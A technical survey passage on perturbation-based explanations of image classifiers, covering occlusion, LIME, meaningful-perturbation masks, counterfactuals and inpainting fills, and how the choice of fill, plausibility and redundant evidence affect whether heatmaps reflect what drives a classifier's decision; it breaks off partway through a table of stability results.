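# Plausibility and decision relevance in perturbation-based explanations of image classifiers

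## What perturbation explanations are asked to do

Perturbation-based explanation is a way of finding out why an image classifier gave a particular answer. An investigator changes the input image, runs the classifier again and compares the two outputs. If covering a dog's head sharply lowers the score for "dog" while covering the lawn leaves it unchanged, the head seems to have mattered. Researchers use such tests to audit classifiers in medicine and other fields where mistakes can do serious harm. They also use them to detect classifiers that have learned a shortcut, such as one that recognises smiling faces by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph.

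The classifier is a function that takes an image, represented as a list of pixel values, and computes a score, or logit, for each class. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the classifier's decision. With only two classes, a single score is enough, and its sign determines the decision. The images on which the two leading classes tie form the decision boundary, and a change that moves an image across this boundary changes the decision.

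A perturbation is any deliberate change of this kind, from a grey square over one corner to a repainted face. Some methods remove parts of the image and draw a heatmap that scores how much each pixel or region matters. Occlusion, the simplest of these, covers one patch of the image x, records f(x) − f(x with the patch covered), where f is the score of the class in question, then moves the cover and repeats. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert and Lundberg, 2020) grouped many explanation methods together as ways of removing features. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which output they track and how they summarize the results.

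A pixel always has some value, so "removing" it means replacing that value with another (grey, blur, noise or generated content). Whoever runs the test chooses the replacement. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no heatmap is free of such choices and that a study should report them along with the heatmap.

Counterfactual methods edit an image until the classifier's decision flips, then output the edited image, called a counterfactual. *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what this adds to a heatmap. Suppose every circle in a data set is twice as large as every square, and the classifier has learned to tell them apart by size. A heatmap can only highlight the object, whether the classifier uses shape or size. Counterfactuals would show larger squares and smaller circles,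 revealing that the classifier uses size as a shortcut.

Removal and counterfactual methods should both change the image in a way that affects the decision, while keeping it similar to what the classifier could encounter in practice. For removal, *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) requires the fill to take away information without pushing the image out of distribution, that is, without making it unlike the classifier's training images. None of the existing fills tested in the paper did both. For counterfactual images, the two demands can be combined in a single optimisation problem.

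### The formulation

Write x for the original image, x′ for the altered one, c for the classifier's decision and d for some measure of distance between images. The task is to

minimise d(x, x′) subject to c(x′) ≠ c(x) and x′ ∈ M.

M is the data manifold, the region of pixel space that contains realistic images. Almost all combinations of pixel values look like static, and photographs of faces or dogs occupy a small part of the space with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) states the problem in essentially this form, and most work on the subject uses some version of it. The problem has three parts, each with its own measure.

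The flip rate, also called validity or success rate, measures how often a method satisfies the constraint on the decision. It is the number of images whose decision the method flipped, divided by the number it attempted. Papers count flips differently. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) counts an image only if it lands in the class the user asked for, which is harder than leaving the original class. *Does Target Class Matter?* (Kareem, Bosman and colleagues) reports one rate that excludes runs cut short by the time limit and another that includes them.

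A flip rate also reflects the classifier as much as the method. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) ran the same search, with the same limits on step size and distance, on pairs of classifiers with nearly equal accuracy. The search changed the classifiers' internal representations of the images rather than the pixels. Two classifiers of handwritten digits differed by about one percentage point in accuracy but by 65 points in flip rate.

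Proximity is how small d(x, x′) is, so it depends on the choice of d. The usual choices are the sum of the pixel differences, the sum of their squares, or the largest single difference. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that a digit rotated by a few degrees is far from the original by these measures, though to a person it has hardly changed. They therefore measure distance along the data manifold. The closest x′ may also be uninformative. Bender and colleagues give the example of a face already on the border between "smiling" and "serious", where the smallest change that flips the classification may be a faint mixture of unrelated pixels. A reader would learn more from a larger change confined to the mouth.

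Plausibility, or realism, is how likely the altered image is under the distribution of real images. Instead of requiring x′ to belong to M, Sevellec and colleagues require its probability density among real images of the new class to be at least some small ε. This is stricter than requiring a realistic image, because a flawless photograph of a cat that the classifier calls a dog is realistic but too improbable among real images of dogs to pass.

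Nobody knows the true density, so every study uses a computable substitute. The *CEL* (2026) benchmark uses the likelihood under a separately trained density model. Gemou and colleagues use the distance to the twentieth-nearest real example of the new class. Sevellec and colleagues use the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the average and spread of features that another network extracts from a batch of altered images and a batch of real ones. Because this distance is computed over batches, it cannot be used to judge whether any single image is believable.

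Without the constraint x′ ∈ M, the nearest image across the decision boundary is usually an adversarial example, altered so slightly that people see no change of class. If the prediction does not have to flip, the solution is x itself, at distance zero, which is realistic but uninformative.

Methods are meant to flip the predicted class, but they can fail to do so in practice. When Sevellec and colleagues tested FastDiME on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, it reached the requested class for only 16% of images. They note that its realism scores then reflect realism in general and carry little information about a change of class. Bender and colleagues, however, recorded a flip rate of 100% for FastDiME on a classifier of smiling faces, so the failure is not inherent to the method.

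Most software minimises a weighted sum instead of enforcing the constraints strictly. The sum might be a penalty for missing the target class plus λ times the distance from the original, where the user sets λ by hand. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) warn in *LeapFactual* that too much weight on similarity can yield adversarial examples. At a still higher λ, the best x′ moves back towards x and the predicted class no longer changes.

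### A worked example

The conflict can arise even when an "image" has only two coordinates, its position t along a line and its distance u from that line. Real data lie on the line, where u = 0, with class A at t between 1 and 3 and class B at t between −3 and −1. The classifier computes the score t + 10u and predicts class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. It classifies all real data correctly because the score equals t on the line.

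Start from the class A point at t = 2. Its score is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88% for A.

| Move from t = 2, u = 0 | Length | New score | Decision | Where it lands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off the line, to u = −0.21 | 0.21 | −0.1 | B | Off the data |
| Along the line, to t = 1 | 1 | 1 | A | Among real A |
| Along the line, to t = −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.1 | B | In the gap between the classes |
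| Along the line, to t = −1 | 3 | −1 | B | Among real B |

A step of just over 0.2 off the line flips the decision, but the resulting point lies outside the data. A realistic step of at most 1 gets no further than t = 1, where the probability of A has dropped to 73% but the decision does not change. The nearest realistic point that flips the decision is 3 away, about fifteen times the length of the off-line step, because no real data lie just past t = 0.

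The same holds for all of class A. A step of 0.31 off the line flips every point, but none of the resulting images is plausible. Realistic steps of length 1 flip none of them, because even the closest class A point is 2 away from class B. Gemou and colleagues sort their search results into three corresponding categories: unsupported flips, which end where there is little real data; cases with no flip within the budget; and supported flips, which an explanation needs.

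Nothing in the data rules out the factor of 10, though it may look contrived. Every real point has u = 0, so a score of t + 0.1u or t − 500u would fit the data just as well, and training does not favour any of them. Dombrowski and colleagues point out more generally that a classifier learns only from data on the manifold, which leaves its behaviour in directions away from the manifold poorly specified. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) explains geometrically how a boundary can separate two classes cleanly where the data lie, extend beyond the data, and run very close alongside them.

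Dombrowski and colleagues also measured the effect on data lying on a helix, a one-dimensional curve in three-dimensional space, with the upper half as one class and the lower half as the other. They ran 1,000 successful searches of each of two kinds. Searches free to move anywhere in the space ended at a median distance of 2.34 from the curve, while searches that moved in the coordinates of a generator, a model trained to reproduce the data, ended at a median distance of 0.01. Every search reached the target class with the required confidence, so flip rates would not have distinguished the two kinds.

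Heatmaps have the same problem. Suppose t and u are two patches of an image in which t = 2. Overwriting t with 0 lowers the score by 2 points, while overwriting u with 0 leaves it unchanged, so t gets all the credit. With a fill value of −0.3, overwriting t lowers the score by 2.3 points and overwriting u lowers it by 3. The heatmap then ranks u as more important, although u has the same value in every real image.

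### Weak and strong decision relevance

The step off the line flips the decision, so u is relevant to the decision in the weak sense, which requires only that a change flip the decision by any means. The strong sense also requires the flip to come through features that drive the classifier on ordinary images. The coordinate t meets this requirement, but u does not, because it never varies among real data and so cannot account for any difference between their scores.

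Weak relevance is easy to establish because anyone can confirm it by running the classifier once more. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) notes that a counterfactual that flips the decision agrees with the classifier by construction. The paper therefore defines faithfulness separately, by how well a counterfactual fits what the model learned about the data in training. Besides a flip, Bender and colleagues want the classifier to respond strongly to the change, and in a way that is typical of its wider behavior.

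In the worked example, the realism constraint alone would ensure strong relevance, since only t varies along the line. But real images vary in many ways at once, and Bender and colleagues note that a classifier can have untypical local quirks among realistic images too.

Strong relevance concerns the features a classifier uses, whether or not it should use them. Bender and colleagues trained a classifier on face images in which a copyright tag in the corner correlated with smiling. If the classifier relies on the tag, an edit that removes the tag without changing the mouth is strongly relevant and exposes a fault worth repairing.

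They also argue that a counterfactual that looks poor but clearly shows which features the classifier uses is more valuable than one that looks good but does not show them. Dombrowski and colleagues, by contrast, insist that a counterfactual must be a realistic sample if it is to reveal how the network behaves on the data. The two positions differ less than they appear to. A slightly blurred face with darker hair still tests the classifier's response to hair colour, whereas a face overlaid with structured noise tests the classifier where training did not determine its behaviour. On this reading, realism is a means to strong relevance, and small visual flaws matter less than leaving the data distribution altogether.

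### Plausible images and plausible explanations

"Plausibility" has a second meaning in research on explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language models, uses the word for how convincing an interpretation is to humans and contrasts it with faithfulness, which is how accurately the interpretation reflects the model's reasoning. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, similarly treats plausibility as agreement with human expectations. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), researchers usually measure it by asking people for ratings or by comparing the explanation with one that a person wrote. The result depends on which people they ask, since a layman may accept a medical explanation full of technical terms when a doctor would spot the flawed reasoning.

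The plausibility of an image is different from the plausibility of an explanation. It depends on how well the altered picture fits the distribution of real pictures, not on anyone's opinion of the explanation. In the case of the smiling-face classifier, a photograph with its copyright tag deleted is entirely believable. Most people will find the deletion absurd as an explanation of why the classifier stopped reporting a smile, yet it may be correct. An explanation can also look convincing without depending on the classifier. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) cites edge detectors, which produce convincing heatmaps by tracing the outlines of objects, without using the classifier at all.

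The literature on counterfactual images sometimes treats plausibility to people and closeness to the data as the same thing. Kareem and colleagues use plausibility to cover both an explanation's interpretability and its closeness to the original data. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, ask for changes that are plausible "from a human perspective" and then interpret this as lying within the data manifold. This interpretation works for visible damage such as noise or smeared faces, which people and density models both tend to reject. It fails when a classifier relies on a shortcut, because the most informative image can then be realistic but unexpected.

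## Why grey, blurred or noisy patches give misleading answers

The foundational methods for explaining image classifiers by perturbation are occlusion, LIME and Meaningful Perturbation, published between 2013 and 2017. All three usually fill the removed part of the image with grey or blur. Many later methods extend one of them, and researchers still use them as baselines.

A grey, blurred or noisy patch can leave some of the evidence in place or add a misleading pattern of its own. Even when it does neither, the classifier's output may not change if another part of the image holds the same evidence.

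### How the three methods remove pixels

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used occlusion, covering parts of a photograph with a grey square, to find out whether a classifier locates the object or relies on its surroundings. When the square hid the face of a Pomeranian photographed with a ball, the probability of the correct class dropped sharply and the classifier's top answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

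The investigator chooses the size of the square and the length of each step. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, moved a 29 × 29 pixel square across 224 × 224 pixel images, three pixels at a time. That gives 66 positions in each direction, so a single heatmap takes 4,356 runs of the classifier. Each run hides one compact area, so occlusion never tests two distant parts of the image together.

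LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, hides many regions at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure, which for images runs as follows:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Grey out a random selection of superpixels, run the classifier, and repeat many times. Agarwal and Nguyen used 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered images by default.
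3. Give each altered image z the weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
4. Fit a linear model g, which adds up one coefficient for each visible superpixel, by minimising Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]², where f(z) is the classifier's output.

The coefficients form the heatmap. To keep it readable, Ribeiro and colleagues select a few superpixels with Lasso, a regression method that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then refit the model on those alone.

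Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, let an optimiser choose the region. Their mask m assigns each pixel a value between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the pixel alone and 0 replaces it with the fill. They tried an average colour, random noise and a blurred copy of the image. If Φ(x; m) is the altered image and f_c the probability of class c, the "deletion game" is to

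minimise λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x; m)).

The first term measures how much of the image the mask deletes, the second measures how much of the class probability is left, and λ sets the weight of the first relative to the second. A "preservation game" instead minimises λ‖m‖₁ − f_c(Φ(x; m)) to find the smallest part of the image that keeps the probability high.

In this plain form the search tends to exploit quirks of the network. On a photograph of a cup, the mask added structured swirls along the rim. On another photograph it put sharp-edged marks in the sky and left alone the pole that it should have deleted. Fong and Vedaldi responded by learning a coarse mask of 28 × 28 values and enlarging it, penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring values, and averaging the score over small random shifts τ of the image:

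minimise λ₁‖1 − m‖₁ + λ₂ Σ‖∇m‖³ + E_τ[f_c(Φ(x shifted by τ; m))].

Fong and Vedaldi also settled on blur as the usual fill, because grey and noise create sharp contrasts more easily. The results could be informative. For an image that the classifier labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered the spoon, and blurring the spoon by hand lowered the score more than blurring the jar. They suspected that the training photographs of chocolate sauce contained more spoons than jars, and looking at some of them seemed to confirm this.

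### Evidence that survives the fill

Agarwal and Nguyen tested whether the usual fills remove an object. They took 1,000 photographs of birds, used a separate network to outline the bird in each, and filled the outline in four ways. One fill came from an inpainter, a model that paints plausible background into a hole. They then ran the Inception-v3 classifier on the filled images.

| Content of the bird's outline | Images classified correctly | Similarity to the original (1 = identical) |
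|---|---|---|
| Original bird | 92.3% | 1.000 |
| Blur | 26.4% | 0.941 |
| Grey | 13.3% | 0.731 |
| Inpainted background | 8.9% | 0.707 |
| Noise | 4.4% | 0.692 |

A random guess among a thousand classes would be right 0.1% of the time, but the classifier still named the correct species or type of bird in more than a quarter of the images where blur was supposed to remove the entire bird. In these cases, a heatmap based on blur would understate the bird's importance.

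Some of the remaining accuracy may come from the surroundings, since water or a bird feeder narrows the possibilities. The outline is another clue, and it stays visible with blur, grey and noise. But blur also preserves information inside the region. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred the whole of each of 2,000 photographs, the mean probability of the correct class was still 0.32. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found that people could also roughly make out what fully blurred photographs showed.

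For Meaningful Perturbation masks, Fong and Vedaldi measured the fall in probability relative to a fully blurred image, so matching that image's score counted as complete suppression. This makes masks comparable across images, but the explanation leaves out any evidence that survives the blur, such as overall colour.

Noise is the least realistic of the four fills but removed the class best, so a fill can evidently remove a class well without being plausible. Agarwal and Nguyen describe inpainting as more effective than the common techniques at removing the features of a class, but their table shows this for blur and grey but not for noise. The 4.4% accuracy with noise is still ambiguous, because accuracy falls both when the evidence disappears and when the fill introduces a distracting pattern. If the noise also disrupted the classifier's use of the background, that figure overstates how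 cleanly it removed the bird.

### Decisions that change because of the fill

Greying out the background can sharply lower a classifier's probability for an object that is still in view. Agarwal and Nguyen's classifier gave "freight car" a probability of 0.832 for a photograph of one. A grey square over part of the car lowered this to 0.391, but when LIME greyed out background superpixels and left the car visible, it fell to 0.003. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the background mattered far more than the car.

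Grey patches can themselves resemble objects that the classifier recognises. Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME on 200 photographs, with 500 altered versions of each, and recorded the classifier's top prediction for all 100,000. About 20.5% of the predictions fell into three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). These classes would have received 0.3% if the predictions had been spread evenly over the thousand classes. The share could differ on a random sample, because they chose the photographs from opposite extremes, half where inpainting made LIME more stable and half where it made LIME less stable.

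When most altered images score close to zero, the scores vary too little for the linear fit to estimate each superpixel's effect reliably. For a photograph of a kuvasz, a large white dog, LIME's altered images got near-zero probabilities almost regardless of what they hid, and the classifier labelled four of the five published examples "paper towel". The heatmap then depends on which superpixels the random draw selected. Agarwal and Nguyen repeated LIME with five random seeds on 1,000 photographs, using 500 altered images each time. The rank correlation between the heatmaps averaged 0.57 with 50 superpixels and 0.16 with 150.

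Occlusion is less drastic but shows the same effect. A grey square of 53 × 53 pixels placed entirely outside the object's bounding box changed the probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for a square filled with inpainted content. Grey squares therefore spread importance into a halo around the object.

Jain and colleagues call the effect missingness bias. They blacked out patches of 16 × 16 pixels in photographs and ran ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. As the black area grew, the network increasingly answered maze, crossword puzzle or carton. Once a quarter of the image was black, its answers were largely unrelated to the original class. The decision also flipped quickly when the researchers removed the least conspicuous patches first, so the loss of important content cannot be the main cause. Filling the patches with average or random colours gave similar results.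 Blur, which tends to leave some evidence visible, reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

The choice of fill colour can therefore determine the explanation. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked regions for every pair of colours. On ResNet-50, the heatmaps agreed hardly better than random ones. The team also blacked out the regions that each heatmap ranked highest, and neither LIME's heatmaps nor learned masks flipped ResNet-50's decisions faster than a random ranking did. This is limited evidence against the heatmaps, because the test also uses black patches and so has the same bias. The learned masks also used black, although Fong and Vedaldi had recommended blur.

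Learned masks have a further weakness, because the optimiser searches for anything that lowers the score. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* that artefacts can easily satisfy the deletion objective, since they only need to raise the probability of any of the 999 other classes. Fong and Vedaldi had some evidence that their safeguards worked. When they simplified learned masks into plain shapes and applied them to 5,000 photographs with grey, noise and blur, the scores fell quickly with all three. So the masks did not depend on fine patterns tuned to one fill, though an effect common to all three fills would also have passed this test.

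### Changing the classifier instead of the fill

Some researchers keep the crude fill and try to make the classifier respond sensibly to it. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches blacked out. Masked images then resembled its training data, and LIME's heatmaps did better than random ones. But the retrained network is a different classifier, so an explanation of it may not hold for the one in use.

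Another solution is to use a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and processes them as a set, so an investigator can remove a patch without replacing it. Even with large parts of the image missing, a small vision transformer mostly kept its original answer or moved to a related class. Convolutional networks cannot be tested this way because they need a complete grid of pixels.

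Transformers still make mistakes when pixels are blacked out. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a vision transformer that correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan. When irrelevant parts of the scan were masked, it classified the scan as healthy, although the tumour was still visible. Across the whole data set, masking shifted its predictions towards "healthy", even when the masks avoided the central patches where tumours are most likely to be.

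Their remedy corrects the network's output without changing the network. It replaces z, the list of class scores for a masked image, with Wz + b, where W and b are chosen so that the corrected answer matches the classifier's decision on the intact image as often as possible. On medical images, text and tables, this often reduced the shift in class frequencies more than retraining or architectural changes did, and it improved accuracy on masked inputs. However, the correction uses only the scores, so a scan with a visible tumour and a scan with a hidden one get the same corrected answer if their scores are the same.

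Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, address a related fault, the mismatch between a classifier's confidence on perturbed inputs and how often it is right. They divide all the scores by a number T, fitted separately for each level of masking. This made explanations more stable. By design, it doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so the original decisions are preserved, but a freight car misclassified as a jigsaw puzzle is still misclassified, with a different confidence.

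### Evidence that is present twice

A perfect fill would still leave a problem with removing one region at a time. Suppose a classifier can recognise a bird by its head or by its tail, and either is almost enough:

| Visible cues | Probability of the class |
|---|---|
| Head and tail | 0.95 |
| Head only | 0.93 |
| Tail only | 0.93 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

When occlusion covers the head and tail separately, the probability drops by only 0.02 each time, but covering both together would have lowered it by 0.90. The heatmap is therefore nearly blank at the head and tail, where it should be brightest. A background patch would rank above both if covering it lowered the probability by 0.09, even if that drop occurred merely because grey squares disturb the classifier.

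*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) illustrates the mechanism with a tiny network whose output reaches its maximum when either of two inputs is on. When both are on, switching off just one doesn't change the output. The gradient, which measures the response to a very small change, is also zero, so gradient-based methods miss the inputs' importance too.

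LIME does better, because some of its samples hide both cues. If all four combinations in the table count equally, the linear fit gives the head and the tail a coefficient of 0.45 each. However, a second classifier with probabilities of 0.95, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.05 gets the same coefficients, even though each cue supplies half of its evidence. The two heatmaps are identical, although losing the head lowers the probability by 0.02 for the first classifier and 0.45 for the second. Giving more weight to lightly altered images, as LIME does, lowers the first classifier's coefficients towards the 0.02 that occlusion gives.

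Ribeiro and colleagues warned that a linear model may not be faithful if the classifier is strongly non-linear close to the image, and proposed reporting how well the linear model fits. Doing so here would reveal a problem that the heatmap alone does not show, since the linear model predicts a probability of 1.165 for the untouched bird image.

With Meaningful Perturbation, the map depends on whether one plays the deletion game or the preservation game. Suppose the size penalty is 0.1 for each cue and the mask with the lowest total is chosen. In the deletion game, removing both cues gives 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25, removing one gives 0.1 + 0.93 = 1.03, and removing neither gives 0.95, so the best mask covers head and tail. In the preservation game, keeping one cue gives 0.1 − 0.93 = −0.83 and keeping both gives 0.2 − 0.95 = −0.75, so the map shows only the head or only the tail. Neither map shows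 that the cues are interchangeable. The deletion search can also stall if it starts from the intact image, where weakening one cue barely changes the score. Fong and Vedaldi start from a circular mask that is already large enough to suppress the class, which avoids this problem if the circle covers both cues.

Testing regions in combination would expose the redundancy, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Fifty superpixels form 1,225 pairs and 230,300 sets of four. With grey or black fills, each additional filled region also makes the image less like the training data, which increases missingness bias.

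White, Ngan and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination*, approach the problem through the philosophy of causation. An effect is overdetermined when several causes are present and each would have been sufficient. The standard example is a firing squad: every shot would have killed the prisoner, so no single soldier's shot made the difference. Their method, CLEAR Image, takes an X-ray that the classifier considers diseased and a healthy-looking version of it from an image generator. It replaces segments of the first with the matching segments of the second, trying every combination of up to four segments as well as random larger ones. It then fits the classifier's responses with a logistic equation,

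p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b + Σ wᵢzᵢ,

and zᵢ is 1 if segment i comes from the diseased X-ray and 0 if it comes from the healthy version. This curve flattens as p approaches 1, so a second sufficient cause can raise s while hardly changing p. LIME's straight line has no such ceiling. For the bird, a logistic equation can match the last three rows of the table exactly and still predict 0.9997 for the first, much closer to 0.95 than LIME's 1.165.

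The equation also shows which segments are enough on their own to produce the diagnosis. In one chest X-ray, b was −4.9, which gives the healthy version a disease probability of about 0.01. A probability above 0.99 requires s to exceed 4.6. Inserting only segment 9 of the diseased X-ray, which has a weight of 11.7, raises s to 6.8, and inserting only segment 11 also raises it above 4.6. Changing the diagnosis back to healthy required replacing four segments together, including these two. The equation predicted a disease probability of 0.08 after this change, and the classifier returned 0.09.

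White and colleagues tested the method on 95 X-rays and found that 17% were overdetermined in this sense. They also counted how many segments had to be replaced to flip the decision. One was enough for 17% of the images, 78% needed two, three or four, and the rest did not flip within four. A method that replaces one segment at a time would therefore have failed to flip the decision for the other 83%. Most of these images need not contain redundant evidence, since a single large abnormality can extend over several segments. Conversely, if the segmentation cuts one abnormality in two, each half may count as a sufficient cause. The 17% rate of overdetermination therefore depends on how the method divides the image and on the 0.99 threshold, which the user can change.

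## Replacing removed regions with generated content

An inpainting model can fill a removed region with generated content, such as grass where a dog stood or the rest of a half-hidden railway carriage, instead of grey, blur or noise. The altered image then looks like one the classifier might encounter in use. But the rest of the image rarely determines what belongs in the region, so many fills are usually possible, and in principle a method should average over all of them.

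### Averaging over what might be there

The formula for the classifier's average response to all the plausible completions is

p(c | visible part) = E[p(c | visible part, fill)].

Marginalisation averages the classifier's output for a given class over many possible fills for the hidden region. The fills are drawn from the distribution of real contents given the visible part of the image, so likely fills count for more. The region's importance is the difference between this average and the classifier's output on the intact image.

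Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, applied the formula to photographs. They slid a 10 × 10 pixel window across the image, drew ten fills at each position and averaged the class probability. They drew the fills from a simple statistical model, which matched them to the surrounding 14 × 14 patch. For comparison, they also filled the window with patches from the same position in other photographs, ignoring the neighbouring pixels. Heatmaps from these comparison fills gave weight to pixels that were easy to predict from their surroundings, for instance on a saxophone, while heatmaps from the matched fills kept closer to the object. Each image took 20 to 70 minutes, depending on the network.

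Zintgraf and colleagues note that when the fill is matched to its surroundings, a region counts as important only if it is both relevant to the class and hard to predict from its neighbours. Covert and Lundberg defend averaging the model's output over such fills as the only way of removing features that is consistent with the axioms of probability. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reject this approach because it can assign importance to an input that the model ignores.

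Their example uses two image patches, A and B, that always match in real images. Both are 0 or both are 1, with equal frequency. The classifier outputs the value of A, and both patches are 1 in the image under study.

| Visible patches | Average output, fill fitted to the visible part | Average output, fill drawn independently |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 0.5 |
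| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With fitted fills, hiding A changes nothing, because B determines A's value. Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be revealed, then assign 0.25 each to A and B, although the classifier never uses B. With independent fills, A gets 0.5 and B gets 0, which is correct. Janzing and colleagues therefore recommend independent fills. However, half of the time, an independent fill puts a 0 next to a 1, a combination that no real image contains.

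Even a perfect generator would not end the conflict between plausibility and decision relevance, because the better the visible part of an image predicts the hidden part, the less we can learn from a plausible fill about whether the classifier uses the hidden part.

### FIDO

A sliding window tests one patch at a time. Chang and colleagues built FIDO, short for "fill in the dropout region", to search over combinations of pixels anywhere in the image. Each pixel u has its own probability θᵤ of staying visible, and the search adjusts these probabilities:

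1. Draw a mask z by tossing a weighted coin for each pixel. With probability θᵤ the result is zᵤ = 1 and the pixel stays; otherwise zᵤ = 0 and the pixel is hidden. This is a Bernoulli mask.
2. Pass the visible pixels to an inpainter, which fills in the rest.
3. Run the classifier and compute the log-odds of the class, s = log p − log(1 − p).
4. Adjust every θᵤ to improve the objective, and repeat for 300 batches of masks.

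The objective is one of the two that Fong and Vedaldi had used, rewritten for random masks:

- Deletion: minimise E[s + λ × number of hidden pixels].
- Preservation: minimise E[−s + λ × number of visible pixels].

The final values of θ form the heatmap. The whole search takes about a minute per image on one graphics processor.

FIDO chooses at random whether to keep or replace each pixel because an inpainter needs a mask that marks every pixel as either present or missing. In Meaningful Perturbation, a pixel can be 40% original and 60% blur. When Chang and colleagues applied a threshold to make those masks binary and then inpainted the holes, the maps were too diffuse or too sparse, depending on the threshold. Random binary choices have no gradient for an optimiser to follow, so FIDO uses a smooth approximation to them during the search.

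The main version, FIDO-CA, fills the holes with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator is trained to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. Covert and Lundberg classify FIDO-CA's removal step as a single generated fill, whereas the formula averages the classifier's responses over possible fills. The search averages over many masks, but it doesn't try several fills for the same hole. With another generator, Chang and colleagues used the generator's average prediction because it worked better than random draws. If a hidden bird is equally likely to be red or blue, for example, the average fill is purple. Using this average departs further from the formula, because a classifier's response to an average image is not the same as its average response to the possible images.

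In tests on 1,971 photographs, FIDO-CA put a smaller share of its highlighted pixels outside the object's bounding box than versions with grey, blurred or noisy fills did. However, it was poor at locating objects. The usual test is to draw a box around the highlighted pixels and count an error if its overlap with the true box is less than half of the total area the two boxes cover. On 50,000 photographs, FIDO-CA's error rate was 57.0%, the worst of six fills. Filling each hole with the average of nearby visible pixels gave 46.7%, and using a fixed box in the centre of every image gave 46.9%.

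Chang and colleagues reply that a classifier may need only a small part of the object, or something beside it. For a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, FIDO-CA also highlighted the net around the fish. They put more trust in the saliency metric, which crops the image to the highlighted box, enlarges the crop and computes

log(share of the image inside the crop, at least 0.05) − log(probability of the class for the crop).

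The metric gives lower, better scores to small crops that the classifier still recognises. FIDO-CA scored −0.021, against 0.433 for the next-best fill. However, the preservation objective optimises for almost the same thing, so the test favours FIDO.

### Adding an inpainter to older methods

Agarwal and Nguyen asked whether a better fill helps if the rest of the method stays the same. Their SP-G is occlusion with an inpainted patch instead of a grey one, and LIME-G inpaints the superpixels that LIME would grey out. Both use DeepFill-v1, the same inpainter as FIDO-CA.

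Adding the inpainter to Meaningful Perturbation did not improve its heatmaps, so the method was first simplified. The resulting deletion method, MP2, starts with nothing hidden on a 28 × 28 grid. At each step it hides the two cells with the largest gradients, and it stops when the class probability falls to chance level, 0.001. MP2 blurs the hidden cells, and its variant MP2-G inpaints them.

They measured localisation errors on 2,000 photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly:

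| Method | Error with grey or blur | Error with inpainting | Images gained out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion / SP-G | 41.9% | 38.95% | 59 |
| LIME / LIME-G | 28.05% | 26.55% | 30 |
| MP2 / MP2-G | 24.4% | 24.03% | about 7 |
| FIDO-CA | – | 27.9% | – |

All three methods improved slightly. A box around the entire photograph, which requires no explanation, has an error of 39.7% or 38.56% (the paper gives both figures). Ordinary occlusion does worse than this box, and SP-G does about as well. For the learned masks, most of the improvement came from going from Meaningful Perturbation to MP2, which cut the error from 29.35% to 24.4%, about thirteen times as much as the inpainter then added. A gain of seven images in 2,000 is too small to credit to the inpainter with any confidence.

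The case for inpainting is stronger on stability, at least for LIME. Agarwal and Nguyen repeated their test of LIME under different random seeds, this time with inpainted fills. They tested the other methods in the same way, varying the patch width for occlusion and the grid size for MP2. They compared the heatmaps with each other using several measures, including structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness, and rank correlation, which compares the order of the scores. Identical heatmaps score 1 on both.

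| Method | Structural similarity: usual fill → inpainted | Rank correlation: usual fill → inpainted |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.698 → 0.781 | 0.404 → 0.317 |
| LIME, 50 superpixels | 0.553 → 0.647 | 0.573 → 0.667 |
| LIME, 150 superpixels | 0.163 → 0.371 | 0.155 → 0.379 |
| MP2 | 0.476 → 0.479 | 0.522 → 0.698 |

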